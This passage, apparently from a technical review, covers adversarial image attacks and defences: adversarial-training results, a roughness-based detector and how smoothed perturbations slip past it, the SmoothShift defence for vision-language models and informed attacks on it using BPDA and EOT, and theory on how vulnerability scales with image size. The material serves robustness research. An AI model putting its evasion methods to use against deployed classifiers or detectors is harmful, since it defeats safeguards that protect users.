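| Training on FGSM | 15.6 | 58.6 | 70.7 | 78.0 |
| Training on PGD | 12.3 | 57.2 | 67.3 | 72.8 |
| Training on SmoothFool, 1 | 37.2 | 11.5 | 42.9 | 53.4 |

The smoother perturbations had higher success rates, but they were also larger, so the difference cannot be attributed to smoothness alone. DeepFool stops just beyond the decision boundary, so a small disturbance from the defence can restore the correct label. A fair comparison would require enlarging the DeepFool perturbations to the same norm as the smoother ones.

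The DeepFool column allows a cleaner comparison because the perturbation is the same kind and size in every row. Training on smooth perturbations left the network two to three times as vulnerable to DeepFool as training on FGSM or PGD did. It also protected well against a one-pixel blur but poorly against wider blurs. Both results suggest that adversarial training protects mainly against perturbations similar to those used in training.

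None of these attacks used knowledge of the defences. Their success rates against HGD and MagNet are therefore evidence that the defences fail, but they do not measure how well an attacker who differentiates through the denoiser would do. Transfer attacks with blurred gradients had also defeated HGD without using knowledge of it.

### Detecting rough perturbations

A detector is meant to recognise attacked images, not to classify them correctly. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) proposes a single number, T, that compares an image's roughness with its brightness by dividing the sum of squared differences between nearby pixel values by the sum of squared pixel values. The "gradient" in the detector's name is this change in brightness across the image and is unrelated to the classifier. "Mimetic" operators compute such changes on a grid and are as accurate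 at the borders as in the interior.

The simplest version of the detector uses only adjacent pixels, so its dependence on correlation is easy to calculate. If a perturbation is unrelated to the picture and has variance v and correlation ρ between adjacent values, it raises the squared difference between neighbours by 2v(1 − ρ) on average. Independent values add 2v and a checkerboard adds 4v, but a smooth perturbation with ρ = 0.99 adds only 0.02v.

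Corbino tested the detector on one photograph of peppers, with the small network SqueezeNet as the target and a budget of 16 grey levels. FGSM raised T to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its original value, depending on the accuracy of the formula, and PGD raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same maximum change left T within 1% of its original value, but this wave was a control pattern, not a successful attack.

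One photograph is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. The proposed threshold comes from a collection of clean images, but Corbino reports no such collection. The detector could not distinguish a clean photograph with twice the value of T, perhaps one of grass or gravel, from the peppers image after PGD.

The large budget also makes detection easier, because the increase in T grows with the square of the perturbation's size. At 16 grey levels, FGSM produces an ℓ2 norm of about 25 on an image of this size. The DeepFool perturbations that Dabouei and colleagues computed on ImageNet networks had average norms between 0.25 and 0.32. If SqueezeNet is similarly fragile, a perturbation that small would raise T by less than 0.1%, even if it were as rough as the FGSM pattern.

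Smoothing also helps the attacker. Independent noise blurred with a Gaussian of 2 pixels has a correlation of 0.94 between neighbours. Even if the attacker has to double the norm to compensate for the blur, T rises only about a quarter as much as it would with the unblurred noise. Corbino acknowledges that an attacker who minimises T could bring it close to its clean value, though the attack would then succeed less often or need a larger perturbation, but did not test such an attack.

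### SmoothShift and the patch grid

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) combines smoothing with small shifts of the image to defend vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about a picture. These models use a vision transformer to divide the picture into patches, so the gradient inside each patch depends on where its pixels lie.

Chen and colleagues tested this dependence by shifting attacked images sideways, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the other. For the model LLaVA-1.5, whose patches are 14 pixels wide, a shift of 3 pixels weakened the attack considerably, but shifts of 14 or 28 pixels weakened it much less. A shift by a whole patch moves the perturbation to different patches without changing its position inside them. In two other models, shifts of one or two patch widths were also less effective against the attack.

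These results support the link between patches and perturbations that gradient maps had suggested. They do not show whether the perturbations are smooth, because either a smooth or a rough pattern within each patch could depend on alignment.

SmoothShift applies one smoothing method and one movement, both chosen at random, to each image. The smoothing methods average nearby pixels but give little or no weight to those across an edge, or smooth less in detailed areas. The movement is a shift, a rotation or a change of scale. The defence needs no retraining and no extra runs of the model.

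In the main tests, the attacker used APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, on the undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows results at 4 grey levels for each part of the defence. The first two columns give a captioning score that rises with similarity to human-written captions, and the last two give the percentage of correct answers.

| Defence | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | TextVQA questions | VQAv2 questions |
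|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean images | 115.1 | 82.5 | 48.6 | 76.4 |
| None, attacked | 15.0 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 30.3 |
| Smoothing only, attacked | 65.3 | 37.8 | 29.2 | 53.0 |
| Movement only, attacked | 94.0 | 61.1 | 40.4 | 66.7 |
| Both, attacked | 101.9 | 66.2 | 42.4 | 69.8 |

Movement alone protected better than smoothing alone on all four datasets, so much of SmoothShift's benefit comes from disrupting alignment with the patch grid, which does not require the perturbation to be rough. Performance on clean images fell only slightly. Among the question tasks, accuracy fell most on TextVQA, which requires the model to read text in the picture, from 48.6% to 45.8%.

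Chen and colleagues also tested SmoothShift against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker passed the gradient through the smoothing and movement, used BPDA to approximate it where one smoothing method switches abruptly between pixels, and used EOT to average the loss over several random settings.

The informed attack lowered TextVQA accuracy, and averaging over more settings generally lowered it further. Accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model under attack, but that model answered only 10.9% of questions correctly at 4 grey levels. The trend also doesn't show how much further a longer attack could lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that an attack optimised for one shift worked best when the defence used that same shift, so keeping the random setting secret matters.

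### Growth with the square root of the number of pixels

Theoretical estimates of vulnerability also depend on assumptions about independence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ask how vulnerability changes with the number of inputs, d, when each pixel can change by the same amount.

Suppose that a single neuron receives all d pixels. Standard initialisation gives its weights independent random values with mean zero and variance 1/d, so that the output has a similar size for small and large images. A typical weight then has magnitude 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack adds the effects of all d weights, which gives a gain of about

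ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

Doubling an image's width quadruples d and therefore doubles the gain. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that the gain would grow in proportion to d. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, that prediction overlooked the fact that typical weights shrink as the number of inputs rises.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the result to deep ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. They assume the weights have mean zero and a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each neuron. They also assume that weights in different layers are independent, that two weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated, and that ReLUs block half of their inputs independently of the weights. These assumptions describe a network before training and do not require the pixels of an image to be independent.

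Correlation between pixels matters during training. If an image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a block, a linear classifier's weights affect its output only through their sum in each block. With two pixels per block, the weights (0.8, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.3) both sum to 0.6, so they give the same output on every enlarged image. But an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can change the output by up to 1.0ε with the first pair and only 0.6ε with the second.

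Ordinary training can leave the harmful difference between weights in place. Each update to a linear classifier is proportional to a training image, so the weights on all copies in a block receive the same update, and any initial difference between them remains. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not exact copies, but gradient descent learns slowly from their small differences, as in the earlier two-pixel example. Strong pixel correlation can therefore preserve the independent random weights that the √d estimate depends on.

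The experiments fit this account. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels wide by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network for each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on size, but ‖g‖₁ grew in proportion to √d even after training. PGD adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about the point where the growth disappeared. Adversarial training penalises differences within a block of copied pixels because they help the attacker.

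For their experiments on real photographs, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank 256-pixel ImageNet images. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way, but adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the originals than on the shrunken versions. Higher-resolution images contain extra information, which a suitably trained network can use to offset some of the attacker's advantage.

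The architecture can also violate the assumptions that weights are independent and have mean zero. Replacing strided convolutions with average-pooling reduced the gradients at initialisation because pooling gives neighbouring pixels equal positive weights.

### Estimates from concentration of measure

A second line of theory starts from the images instead of the weights. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills at least half the volume, a property called concentration of measure. Shafahi and colleagues used this property in 2019 to argue that some adversarial examples are unavoidable even for a perfect classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues restate and test the 2019 theorem in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026).

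The theorem treats an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each between 0 and 1. It assumes that a class's probability density never exceeds some number U and that the classifier assigns less than half the cube to that class. A random image from the class is then either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

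If all pixels were independent and uniformly distributed, U would be 1, and at ε = 1 the probability would be at least 99.3% for any image size. In a 224-pixel colour photograph, a norm of 1 corresponds to a typical pixel change of about two thirds of a grey level.

Correlation makes U much larger because it confines images to a small part of the cube. In a row of pixels with a bell-curve distribution, where the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours and decays exponentially with distance, each additional pixel multiplies the peak density by 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3, relative to independent pixels of the same variance. For n pixels, U therefore grows roughly as exp(0.83n). The theorem guarantees an adversarial example only if πε² exceeds about 0.83n, which means a typical change of 0.51 per pixel, about half the range from black to white.

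Shafahi and colleagues studied the effect of image size by enlarging MNIST digits, copying each pixel into a b × b block. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the results inconclusive because the setting is so simple. Still, copying shows how correlation between pixels can cancel the effect of dimension, so that larger inputs need not make a classifier more vulnerable. A classifier can average each block and then classify the resulting small image. A perturbation of norm ε on the large image changes the small one by at most ε/b, so the attacker needs b times the norm to have the same effect. Because the large image has b² times as many pixels, the change per pixel is the same as for the small image.

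Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of the cube real classes occupy by enclosing each class in a box aligned with its principal components. The box had a volume of exp(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at a width of 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 pixels. The 32-pixel value is close to the 0.83 in the example above, so the theorem is equally uninformative for small perturbations.

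The boxes are rough estimates, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to create at least 30,000 altered images per class from a few hundred or thousand originals. A small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two small classes can lie close together.

Larger images were easier to attack in practice, although the theorem implies little about the images tested. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank seed photographs, food photographs and AI-generated pictures to widths between 64 and 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks with and without defences. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that PGD needed to succeed on 90% of correctly classified images. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell from the smallest images to the largest by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures.

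The √d estimate predicts that the squared change shrinks by a factor of 39, the same factor by which d grows. For undefended convolutional networks on the same two datasets, it shrank by a factor of about 8 to about 130. The direction agrees with the estimate, but no single power of d fits all the networks. These networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so they did not start from the independent weights that the theory assumes.

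One of the four architectures used CLIP, a pretrained vision transformer, and resized every picture to 224 pixels, so the transformer had the same number of inputs whatever the original image size. On food photographs, the squared change needed to attack the undefended CLIP network still fell by a factor of 6.5 between the smallest and largest images. If PGD altered the pictures before resizing, enlarging a 64-pixel picture would have smoothed any perturbation before it reached the transformer. The smaller pictures would then have been harder to attack partly for the same reason that tiling weakens a white-box attack.
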